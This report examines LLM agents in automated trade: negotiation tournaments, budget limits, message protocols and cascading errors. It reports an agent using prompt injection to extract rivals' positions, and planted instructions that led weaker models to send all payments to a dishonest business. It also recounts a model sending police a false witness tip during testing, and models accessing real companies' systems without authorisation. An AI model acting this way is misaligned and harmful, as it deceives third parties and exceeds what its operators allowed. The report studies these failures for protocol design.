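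For the second year running, the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb about the trade and did little elaborate modelling of their opponents. The winner of the harder track calculated a price floor from its expected manufacturing and storage costs, so that every contract should make a profit. Progress also seems to have slowed. In earlier years all the finalists could beat the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the 2024 winner of the easier track was still at the top.

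In the competition's other league, a program makes several deals in sequence, for example to buy exactly ten units from a series of sellers. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that many programs had memory problems. One of the two joint winners searched a tree of possible future deals to a limited depth, while the other bargained as if there would be no later deals.

Simple strategies may do well partly because the tests are simple. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example in which a strategy with no learning and no model of its opponent beat the strongest entries from four past competitions by exploiting regularities in the test cases.

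De Avila-Armenta and colleagues, who work at a freight company's AI lab, ran a tournament closer to a real market. Nine types of negotiating program acted as shippers, who need goods moved, and as carriers, who move them. Each pair had 12 turns to agree on a price, six per side. As in the monotonic concession protocol, no program could take back a concession. The rules also set a price limit for each program, which for carriers was 7.5% below the route's reference price. Any program that broke a rule forfeited that negotiation. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, so a carrier could agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

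The rules set a floor on each carrier's price, but the programs still performed differently. With balanced supply and demand, the best carrier program averaged $98.50 above the reference price and the worst averaged $45.80 below it. Eight of the nine shipper programs had average profits within about $86 of each other, at around $1,100. A carrier program that had learned to bargain without any competitors won work in 62% of negotiations in the balanced market, but in only 16% when shippers were scarce.

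The researchers also entered nine language models under the same rules. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs, the language models lost 32 and won none. The models were open-weight and already old by late 2026, so current models would probably do better. Still, one of them, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had the highest average profit of any shipper, though its lead was small enough to be chance.

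Different instructions alone can produce unequal results. In the MIT contest that PYMNTS described, every entrant used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and could change only its prompt. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covers about 120,000 of the negotiations. Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each one, while dominant agents got more. The agent that used prompt injection to extract its opponents' positions claimed the most value. It also ranked in the bottom 4% for opponent satisfaction, which would matter more between companies that trade every week than in a single encounter.

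A better model can also take money from a weaker one. When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 sell to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the smaller model got 35% of the gains. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it got 52%. But models that ranked high on general ability didn't always bargain well. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other two companies' flagships.

### Limits in a prompt and limits in software

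In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell real products such as phones, cars and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. Each buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price, and was instructed to refuse any deal over budget.

Some buyer agents still overspent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes one with a $500 budget that bought an iPhone for $900, apparently treating the discount from $1,000 as a success. It also reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than if the two agents had been equally capable.

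Liang and Xu found the same kind of failure among weaker models. They instructed agents to reject any deal with a negative expected profit. The three flagship models never accepted such a deal, the mid-tier models did in 0.6% of negotiations, and the three weakest did in 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini alone reached 36%. In most of the bad deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

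Better models have clearly reduced this problem, but a company with thousands of small contracts may still choose a cheap model. The company shouldn't rely on the prompt to impose a limit that ordinary software can enforce, for instance by checking each deal against a signed mandate.

A mandate that the seller can read weakens the buyer's bargaining position, though, because it reveals the buyer's limit. If the chain's mandate allows up to £50 a case, the supplier's agent has little reason to accept £45. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers not to reveal budgets unless necessary. They also found that buyers with high budgets gave in sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. The chain could hide its limit by having its payment provider check the mandate, or by signing one only after the agents have agreed a price.

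Software can also reject invalid moves. In the freight tournament, a small DeepSeek model tried to accept a deal but entered $3,022.19 in a price field that had to be empty, so it was unclear whether the model was accepting the other side's price or proposing its own. The software rejected the message. The model sent it twice more and forfeited the negotiation, a fairly small loss compared with an ambiguous contract.

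Deadlines prevent endless talks, which Zhu and colleagues list among the risks of agents bargaining with each other, but they can also affect who wins. The freight tournament allowed 90 seconds for each reply. The largest DeepSeek model ran on a single workstation with too little graphics memory and nearly always took longer. It won work in 2.5% of negotiations, a result that a faster computer might have changed.

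### Speed and persuasion

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions and buy. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025) filled it with invented restaurants and building contractors, with up to 300 businesses for 100 customers. Agents can chat freely, but an order proposal has set fields for items, quantities and prices, and a payment must identify the proposal it accepts.

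This structure didn't make the customers' agents good at choosing. Depending on the model and the market, they took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never took the third. A business could therefore gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its price. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. With 100 results instead of three, the benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

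A protocol could remove most of the advantage of speed by holding offers until a deadline and releasing them together, much like LLM-X's wait-for-all rule. The order in which the offers are listed might still affect some agents. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses, the strongest models chose among them almost evenly, but a small Qwen model picked the third one more than half the time.

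Persuasion is harder for a protocol to regulate. In the experiments, some businesses could add fake awards, invented customer reviews, warnings about competitors or planted instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Those payments were valid under the protocol because each one correctly identified a real proposal.

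Lorenzoni and colleagues suggest that format checks reduce the threat of prompt injection. A check can reject words in a price field, but if the message has a free-text field, such as special conditions, the same words can go there and the message will pass.

Allowing only numbers protects an agent from persuasive language, but a better bargainer can still beat it with well-chosen numbers. When Liang and Xu repeated their main test without conversation, the agents reached a deal 96.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% with it. The models mostly kept their different bargaining habits, although some shifted. GPT-5-mini's buyers, for instance, went from 42% of the gains to 51%. The freight tournament also had no conversation, and its results were very unequal. Removing the text also prevents the chain from asking whether the supplier has a better paint that could arrive by Friday.

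### Making skill matter less

Some protocols protect weak negotiators by leaving them less to decide. In a sealed-bid auction of the kind William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the chain would buy from the lowest bidder but pay the second-lowest bid. If three suppliers have costs of £41, £43 and £46 a case and each bids its cost, the first supplier wins and receives £43 a case.

That supplier's best bid is its real cost, whatever the others do. If it bids £42, it still wins and receives £43, but if it bids £44, it loses an order that would have earned it £2 a case. A simple program can therefore bid as well as the most capable language model. This could work well for freight and packaging, where supplier agents on Keelvar's platform already calculate their prices from a formula.

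The chain needs several suppliers of the same product, and they can defeat the auction by coordinating their bids. The suppliers also have to trust whoever opens the bids, because a fake bid of £41.50 would save the chain £1.50 a case. An independent platform could run the auction, or the suppliers could demand proof that every bid came from a real company.

Even then, the chain has a reason to misstate its own limit. The paint is worth £50 a case to the chain, but if it announces that it will pay no more than £42, it gets the paint for £42 instead of £43. But if the cheapest supplier's cost turns out to be £43, the chain gets no paint, and a trade worth £7 a case is lost.

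## Miscommunication between LLM agents

Two agents can bargain well and still not have a deal if the hardware chain's agent treats the order as 40 cases of paint and the supplier's agent treats it as 40 tins. EDI reduces that risk with fixed fields and code lists. LLM agents can read ordinary language, so the chain's agent could write "please send 40 cases of white paint by Friday" and might not need a message standard.

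Researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they designed languages for software agents. Those languages were never widely used, but the debate about them is a good guide to what a message between agents has to specify.

### KQML and FIPA ACL

The two best-known agent languages are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), from the early 1990s, and its successor FIPA ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both use speech act theory, which Kimbrough and Moore also applied to EDI. Every message starts with a performative, a word that gives the sender's purpose.

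In FIPA ACL, the chain's order for paint might look roughly like this:

```
(request
  :sender      chain-buyer
  :receiver    paint-supplier
  :content     "(deliver white-paint 40 case)"
  :language    fipa-sl
  :ontology    decorating-supplies
  :reply-with  paint-1109)
```

The performative is `request`. The content describes what the chain wants done, and the ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "case". The supplier's answer repeats the label `paint-1109`, so the chain's agent can match it to the original request. A program that implements the performatives can handle a request, a refusal or a proposal about anything in the vocabulary, whereas X12 often needs a separate code for each combination of message type and subject.

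*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach with clarity and speed, but calls it brittle because all the agents need the same vocabulary in advance and can't cope with anything outside it. It also calls FIPA's attempt at standardisation a failure. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) agrees that the two languages largely stayed in research prototypes, but attributes this instead to their lack of any way to find an agent across the internet, verify who ran it or govern what it did.

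The second explanation seems more convincing, because X12 is at least as rigid as FIPA ACL and companies have used it for decades. But X12 users generally know their partners, have a signed agreement with them and can stop buying from them. A precise language for requests doesn't give strangers a reason to rely on each other.

### Beliefs and commitments

FIPA ACL had another weakness, in how its designers defined the performatives. They used the sender's state of mind. Write B(s, p) for "agent s believes p". Agent s may send agent r an `inform` message with the content p only if two conditions hold:

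- B(s, p) is true.
- s doesn't believe that r already has a view on whether p is true.

The intended effect is B(r, p), meaning that the receiver comes to believe p as well.

Suppose the supplier's agent informs the chain that 40 cases of paint are in stock when the warehouse has 12. The agent broke the standard if it didn't believe this, but followed it if it was simply mistaken. The message is the same either way, and the chain can't look inside the supplier's software, so nobody outside the supplier can tell whether its agent complies.

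A language model has no explicit list of beliefs that its owner can inspect, as some older agents did. Bădică and colleagues explain that a traditional knowledge-based program has a "tell" operation that adds a fact to a permanent store. If someone tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use that fact in the current conversation, but its underlying knowledge doesn't change. Even the owner of an LLM agent will therefore find it hard to say whether the agent satisfies B(s, p).

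The computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed an alternative in 1998, which was to define a message by the public commitment it creates. Later work in this tradition writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. When the supplier accepts the paint order, it creates this commitment:

C(supplier, chain, chain pays £1,800, supplier delivers 40 cases by 9 November)

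Once the chain pays, the supplier owes the delivery unconditionally. The commitment ends when the supplier delivers or the chain releases it. After 9 November, anyone with the messages, the bank record and the delivery note can check whether the supplier met its commitment, without knowing what either agent believed. A statement of fact similarly makes the sender answerable for its truth, as when a supplier reports 40 cases in stock.

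EDI had reached much the same position through the American Bar Association's "acceptance document", since the obligation depends on a message that both sides can see, not on the computers' "beliefs".

Commitments suit LLM agents for the same reason, but they don't remove ambiguity. If the result is "supplier delivers 40 units", both companies can read the commitment and still disagree about whether delivering 40 tins discharges it. The debtor also has to be someone who can pay, so an attribution rule has to identify the company behind the agent.

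### What newer protocols leave as text

Most protocols for LLM agents can carry both fixed fields and ordinary language. Sander and colleagues classified nine open-source protocols, which they checked in July 2025. Every agent-to-agent protocol in the sample, including A2A, could carry both conversation and structured data. Only two protocols were classified as carrying structured data alone, and one of them was MCP, which connects agents to tools. The difference reflects what receives the message, since a tool may need a fixed set of typed variables, while an LLM agent may accept a single piece of text.

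A company that adopts A2A still has to decide how its agents will write an order, because the protocol can deliver "40 cases" either in a labelled field or in the middle of a paragraph. The shopping protocols UCP and ACP have a narrower purpose, since a checkout needs little more than specific items and a total.

Sander and colleagues also looked at who chooses the format. Most of the nine protocols offer several formats that their designers wrote in advance. Two let the agents negotiate a new one at runtime, which departs furthest from EDI.

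### Letting agents agree on a format

EDI's dialects are expensive mainly because people have to write the translation rules. A capable language model could write them from each buyer's implementation guide, and small suppliers would benefit most.

Models can also use information that an EDI translator ignores. In the earlier order for 120 cases of brushes, the £360 total matched the price of 120 single brushes. An LLM agent given the case size could have detected the mismatch and checked whether the chain wanted cases or single brushes. Bădică and colleagues list this ability to clarify ambiguity and negotiate meaning among the main advantages of ordinary language. Another is that developers don't have to design shared vocabularies.

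Agora, a protocol that Samuele Marro and colleagues at Oxford introduced in 2024, tries to keep this flexibility without paying a language model to interpret every message. The chain and a new paint supplier could use it as follows:

1. The agents start in ordinary language, and one of them proposes a written format for paint orders.
2. If the other agrees, both refer to the document by its hash.
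3. Each agent writes or obtains a small program that follows the document.
4. The programs handle routine orders, and the language models return when something unusual happens.

Sander and colleagues explain that Agora's designers wanted a protocol to be versatile (able to handle many kinds of message), efficient (needing little computing to run) and portable (easy for any agent to adopt), but argued that no protocol can fully achieve all three. Ordinary language is versatile and portable but takes a lot of computing to process, while X12 takes little but needs a lot of setup for each new partner. Agora responds to this trade-off by using ordinary language for rare messages and programs for common ones.

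The hash proves that both agents have the same document, but not that they understand it the same way. If the document defines quantity as "the number of units ordered", the chain's program may count cases and the supplier's may count tins. Each program would follow its author's reading of the document, so the mismatch would recur in every order.

Worked examples would help considerably. For instance, the document could require both programs to process a test order for 40 cases and report 240 tins and a price of £1,800. If the supplier's program reported 40 tins, the agents would discover the problem before any paint shipped. EDI partners similarly exchange test orders before going live.

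Groups of agents can also develop conventions without writing anything down. Bădică and colleagues describe experiments in which language models playing a naming game settled on shared names with no central coordination. A small group of agents that consistently used a different name could convert all the others once it was large enough. This is encouraging evidence that agents can learn to understand each other, but it also shows that their conventions could change, which is a concern for a company that wants "case" to mean the same thing in March as it did in January. A written format with a hash would at least make such a change visible.

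Agora was not ready for production when Sander and colleagues assembled their sample. In August 2025, Bădică and colleagues also considered it very early work and doubted that it would be widely accepted, given what had happened to FIPA.

### When fluency hides a disagreement

One argument for fixed formats is that they make missing information easier to detect. An EDI program can reject an order that has no unit code, whereas an LLM agent can guess a plausible unit and reply confidently. These guesses are usually right, so people stop checking them.

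Suppose the supplier's agent reads "40 units" and has a 95% chance of interpreting it correctly. If a wrong delivery costs £200 to sort out, guessing has an expected cost of £10 (5% of £200). If asking takes £15 worth of two clerks' time on the telephone, the agent should guess. But if it can ask the chain's agent for a penny, it should ask unless it is at least 99.995% sure.

LLM agents can ask each other questions so easily that they should rarely need to guess when a mistake would be expensive. But an agent will only ask if it notices that a message has two interpretations. If it reads "unit" as "tin" without considering that it could mean "case", it won't ask, and its fluent reply will give the sender no hint of a problem. A compulsory unit field makes the sender choose between them, even if neither agent noticed the ambiguity.

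Bădică and colleagues report that in coordination tests, LLM agents did well when the decision depended mainly on the rules and the surroundings, but had more trouble when they had to consider a partner's beliefs or hidden information. Spotting a misunderstanding requires considering those same things, and newer models may well be better at it.

Agents can also lose a meaning they agreed on. The chain's agent may explain on Monday that "unit" means a case, and the supplier's agent may start a new conversation on Friday without that explanation. Many agents have some long-term memory, but the company depends on the agent to save the explanation and retrieve it at the right moment. In EDI, the definition is always in the code list.

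### Two proposed standards

Li, Liu and Yuen (2025) argue in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* that agents need one common protocol. They compare the current variety of agent protocols to the "protocol wars" of the 1970s to 1990s, when incompatible systems held back computer networking until TCP/IP, the basis of the internet, became the standard. They also argue that every pair of incompatible agents needs its own connection and that designers tend to add security late.

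LACP has three layers:

- The semantic layer has three basic types of message. PLAN expresses a goal, ACT calls a tool and OBSERVE returns a result.
- The transactional layer signs and numbers messages, and lets several steps succeed or fail together.
- The transport layer delivers the messages over ordinary internet connections.

Li and colleagues built a prototype of LACP and sent 10,000 requests to it and to an unsecured alternative at each of three message sizes. LACP added about 3% to the response time. It made the smallest messages six times as large but the largest only 30% larger. In a security test, someone changed a payment from 100 to 10,000 after the sender had signed it, and the server rejected the altered message. The server also rejected a second copy of a valid message. These tests show that the transactional layer can do a job similar to that of EDI's control numbers and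 signatures, with little overhead.

Li and colleagues don't test whether two agents understand each other. They consider the objection that agents' tasks are too varied for a common grammar, and reply that LACP standardises only a few message types and leaves the content open. This answers the objection well, but gives up most of the protection against miscommunication. A PLAN message must contain a field of ordinary language, so an order for "40 units" could arrive signed, numbered and unaltered, and the supplier could still send 40 tins when the buyer meant 40 cases.

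The comparison with telecommunications has the same limitation. A telephone network can carry a conversation perfectly without interpreting it, so telephone standards never had to define what callers mean by "unit". EDI standards had to define such terms, which makes EDI the closer precedent for trade.

Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, proposes a different protocol, the LLM Delegate Protocol, in which agents choose how structured their messages are. The least structured option is plain text. The next is a "semantic frame", which has separate labelled fields for the type of task, the instruction and the form of answer the sender wants. Each agent also has an identity card that describes its model, costs and abilities.

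Both proposals cover some of the same ground as an X12 purchase order:

| Feature | X12 | LACP | LDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed content | Fixed fields and code lists | Set fields for tool calls; ordinary language for plans | Labelled fields or plain text, as the agents agree |
| Message identifiers | Control numbers and an order number | Intent and transaction numbers | A signature and one-time number on each message |
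| Receipts | 997 | Status in an OBSERVE message | Task updates and results |
| Business acceptance | 855 | No separate message | Covers the terms of a session, such as a budget, but has no message for a trade |
| Versioning | Version of the standard, in the group header | None among the core message fields | Model and software versions, on the identity card |
| Test-or-live mark | T or P on the envelope | None among the core message fields | None in the message design |

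LACP's largest gap for trade is business acceptance. LACP borrows the idea of a two-phase commit, in which every computer first reports whether it is ready and the change goes ahead only if all of them are. This is useful for booking a flight and a hotel together, but a computer that is ready to record an order hasn't necessarily been authorised to accept the order's price.

LDP also handles errors in a way that would be risky in trade. If a structured message fails its format check, the agents fall back to a simpler format and finally to plain text, so that communication never stops completely. In a simulation of 40 communication failures, LDP completed every task and A2A completed 35%, although Prakash notes that these results follow from the rules of each protocol. Falling back is sensible for a summary or a translation, but for an order with an invalid unit code it would replace a visible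 error with a guess, which the European EDI agreement forbids.

### Evidence from teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) is the best-known study of how groups of LLM agents fail. It examines records of agent teams working on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the results. Misalignment accounted for roughly a third of the failures.

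Misalignment here includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, ignoring what another agent said, and drifting away from the task. A required field could force an agent to supply information it would otherwise leave out, but it couldn't make the receiver pay attention to it. The agents were on the same team and had no reason to mislead each other, so the proportions could be quite different for agents representing a buyer and a seller.

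Prakash compared structured and free-text messages more directly. Three small models on one computer carried out 20 tasks in each format, such as passing on a line of reasoning, transferring background information and verifying a result. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers out of 10.

| Format | Average tokens | Average time | Quality | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
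| Plain text | 1,215 | 24.1 seconds | 5.54 | 5.85 |
| A2A-style JSON | 1,128 | 23.4 seconds | 5.47 | 5.75 |
| Semantic frame | 765 | 14.0 seconds | 5.70 | 5.50 |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and JSON is a common format for structured data.)

The semantic frames used 37% fewer tokens than plain text, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The A2A-style messages used only 7% fewer, because they put the same wordy text inside a JSON wrapper. A buyer's agent does much the same thing when it sends a paragraph in a field called "order".

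The quality scores varied so much from task to task that, with 20 tasks per format, the true difference between frames and text could be around two points in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that structure can save money, but not whether it improves or harms understanding. It also graded the answers without checking whether a second agent acted on the right interpretation. An experiment closer to trade would give two agents an ambiguous order and count the wrong deliveries.

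Labelled fields can also mislead the agents that read them. In another of Prakash's tests, a model combined the opinions of three others on 15 tasks. Its answers averaged 7.85 with no information about the opinions' reliability, 7.65 with accurate information, and 6.85 when one opinion had a falsely high confidence score of 0.99 and a label marking it as verified. Prakash concludes that confidence scores do harm unless someone verifies them. With only 15 tasks and widely varying scores, a one-point drop could easily be chance, but the concern is reasonable. The word "accepted" in a 997 can mislead EDI users in the same way.

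These results leave room for a compromise in which the agents discuss a purchase in ordinary language and then put the binding terms into typed fields. This would keep most of the flexibility, but the discussion might contradict the fields, so the companies would have to agree in advance that the fields prevail.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was in an automated test where its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a police site that collects information about open cases.

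The model filled in the form as if it were a witness. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

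The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

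The incident involved two misunderstandings. First, Anthropic presumably didn't want invented evidence sent to the police, but the word "destructive" left the model to judge whether submitting a form counted. Second, the form presented an exercise as a witness statement. FIPA's rule for `inform` would have forbidden the message if the model didn't believe it, but the police couldn't check what the model believed. Under Singh's approach, somebody would have been answerable for the statement, but the police didn't know who.

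A police tip form has little in common with a purchase order, and nobody designed it for software, but two features of EDI are still worth comparing with what happened. The first is the mark that separates test data from live data. If Anthropic's software had marked everything the model sent as test data, and the police website had recognised the mark, the site could have discarded the tip automatically.

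Marking a message as a test requires the website's cooperation. EDI partners agree on the mark before they exchange tests, but Anthropic's model was visiting random pages whose owners had made no such agreement. An ordinary web form has no standard place for a test mark, and writing "this is a test" in the text box would still have left the police with a strange message about a real murder. If anyone could use the mark, a mistake in the sender's settings could also make a real tip disappear.

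The sender may also be wrong about whether it is in a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. A test mark on their messages would have been false.

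The second device is a reply channel. If the website had sent an automatic receipt to an address that Anthropic's staff monitored, they might have learned about the tip that night instead of 72 days later. A receipt that only the model could read would probably have changed nothing. Anthropic also could not have learned from a receipt whether any police officer had seen the tip.

A reply from a person would have revealed more. If a detective had asked "What description do you mean?" and reached a member of Anthropic's staff, the answer would have exposed the tip immediately. Anthropic could also have easily withdrawn the tip through the same channel. But this requires a sender the police can identify, and many real witnesses will only come forward if they can stay anonymous. A tip line that required verified senders might keep out a few false tips from software but lose true ones from people.

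Neither device would have stopped the model from sending the tip, but blocking form submissions in ordinary software outside the model would have. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic took a broader step and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

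## Cascading errors

The false tip to the Philadelphia police ended up as spam and went no further. Trading software is more likely to act on a message and then send messages of its own, so one mistake can reach companies that have never dealt with whoever made it.

Harm spreads through automated trade in three ways. One system can pass wrong data to the next, as when an incorrect unit code is copied from an order to a packing list and then to an invoice. Companies that react sensibly to a small change in demand can amplify it until warehouses overflow, even if every message is accurate. If many companies depend on one hub, such as a clearing house, its failure can stop them all at once.

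### Errors passed along a chain

Suppose ten agents handle an order in turn, from the shop's stock count to the supplier's invoice, and each has a 5% chance of introducing an error. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a check after each step corrects 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and the chance of a correct result rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes a similar calculation for agents that each do part of a task, under three stated assumptions: the agents' errors are independent, a single surviving error ruins the result, and the hub that checks the work catches a constant share of errors. LLM agents can easily break the first assumption because many run on the same few models.

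A checker that uses the same model as the agent it checks may misread an order in the same way. Suppose half of all errors are shared misreadings that the checker never catches, and it catches 80% of the rest. It catches 40% of errors overall, which leaves a 3% error rate per step and a 74% chance of a correct result. A company that tested its checker on random typing errors would expect a 90% chance.

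Shared errors can leave more orders correct than independent errors would. If all ten agents fail on the same 5% of orders, the other 95% come through correctly, compared with 60% if the errors are independent. But comparing the agents' answers won't reveal the bad orders, because the agents agree. A majority vote of three agents would be wrong only 0.7% of the time with independent errors, but 5% of the time if the agents always err together. In that case, the company has paid for two extra agents without improving accuracy.

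Agents at different companies can make the same mistake at the same time. If a hundred suppliers use the same model and it misreads a retailer's new order form, all of them could ship the wrong quantity on the same day.

### Experiments with teams of agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse an error is when every agent receives it. Using three of Alibaba's Qwen models, they arranged agents in six kinds of team and asked them questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They gave false information either to all the agents, through their shared input, or to only one.

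False information given to the whole team lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while false information given to a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate initially but still lost 21 to 33 points when the whole team received the error. All the agents in a team ran on the same model in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of sharing a model. It is still good evidence that teammates can often correct an error if they have an independent source for the facts.

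How a team of agents is organized also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, office work and programming. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Extra turns of reasoning | Error amplification in the work records |
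|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose answers a program joins together | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised agents, which debate with each other | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised agents, which report to a coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid of coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, from the agents' work records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It can't mean that a team failed 17 times as often as the single agent, which already failed 53.4% of its tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the averages in the table imply 1.18 for the independent agents and roughly 1 for the other teams. In their statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success once they accounted for the teams' other differences.

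The coordinator reduced the rate at which agents left out necessary information by about two thirds, but reduced numerical errors, including mistakes in unit conversion, by only about a quarter. In the hybrid teams, numerical errors became more common. That is discouraging for trade, where confusing cases with tins is this kind of mistake.

Using fewer agents can also reduce errors. In a planning task where each step depended on the last, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. In the ten-step example, cutting the chain to five steps would raise the chance of a correct result from 60% to 77% without any checking.

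Errors don't always grow as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which agents built on earlier agents' answers. In chains of three, the average hallucination score, a measure of unsupported claims, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents apparently lost some correct facts while removing doubtful claims. An agent that edits a purchase order in this way might delete a genuine delivery instruction along with a rumour about a shortage.

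Finding where an error began can be harder than noticing it. In another of their tests, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and then tried to identify that agent. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was right only 43% of the time, because later agents were reacting to bad input. A method that accounted for changes in each agent's input was right 77% of the time. In a supply chain, those inputs and outputs belong to different companies, which may not want to share them.

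### The bullwhip effect

Procter & Gamble noticed that distributors' orders for its nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, call this the bullwhip effect. Orders vary more than sales, and the variation grows at each stage further from the customer. They identify four causes:

- **Forecasting.** A shop that sells more paint this week expects to sell more next week, so it orders enough to replace what it sold and also to hold a larger stock.
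- **Rationing.** If buyers expect a shortage, they order more than they need in order to get a larger share.
- **Batching.** A shop that pays a fixed charge per delivery may order once a month, so its supplier receives one large order and then nothing for weeks.
- **Price changes.** Buyers stock up during a promotion and buy little afterwards.

Rationing can greatly inflate orders. Suppose a supplier has 300 cases of paint and three chains need 150 each. If the supplier divides the paint in proportion to the orders and everyone orders honestly, each chain gets 100. If one chain orders 300 instead, it gets the 150 it needs and the others get 75 each. All three therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and the supplier receives orders for more paint than the chains need.

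Before this paper, the main explanation was human error. John Sterman had studied the psychology of the effect using the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which players manage the stages of a supply chain, and found that they tended to forget about goods they had already ordered. Lee and colleagues agree that this happens, but prove that perfectly rational companies can cause a bullwhip effect too. If they are right, more intelligent agents won't necessarily remove it.

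Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how large the effect of forecasting must be. Suppose the hardware chain forecasts weekly sales by averaging the past p weeks, and deliveries take L weeks. Each week it orders enough to replace what it sold and to keep L weeks' worth of expected sales in stock or on the way. Its order is then:

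order = (1 + L/p) × last week's sales − (L/p) × sales in the week that has just dropped out of the average

With L = 4 and p = 8, this is 1.5 times last week's sales minus half the sales of the week that dropped out of the average. If the chain normally sells 40 cases a week and sells 48 in one week, it orders 52. Eight of the 12 extra cases replace the extra sales. The other four add to its stock, because the chain holds four weeks' stock and the average has risen by one case a week. When the busy week drops out of the average eight weeks later, the chain orders only 36.

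Variance measures how far a quantity spreads around its average. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variances of the two terms add, so the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is:

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here that comes to 2.5, which is a lower bound because a chain that also adjusts its safety stock will order even more erratically. Simulations in Chen, Drezner and colleagues' chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* came close to the bound. The model assumes that a company can return surplus stock for free, but the simulations indicated that this assumption makes little difference.

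The supplier sees only the chain's orders and forecasts from those, so the amplification multiplies. Over two stages with the same numbers, the bound is 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25. If the chain also sends the supplier its actual sales figures, both can forecast from the same data. The delivery times then add up to eight weeks, and the formula gives 1 + 2 + 2, or 5. Sharing the data helps, but orders still vary five times as much as sales. Sharing helps more in longer supply chains. Over four stages, the bound is about 39 without shared data and 13 with it.

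If agents sped up ordering and shipping enough to cut the delivery time from four weeks to one, the formula's bound for a single stage would fall from 2.5 to 1.28. But an agent that reacts strongly to the latest news behaves much like one that averages only a few weeks of demand, which raises the bound. With p = 2 and a four-week delivery time, it is 13. Keeping a fixed stock target would avoid this kind of amplification, but the shops would run short if demand rose permanently.

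### LLM agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player orders from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, shipments usually take two weeks, and the players can't talk to each other. Unfilled orders and unsold stock both cost money.

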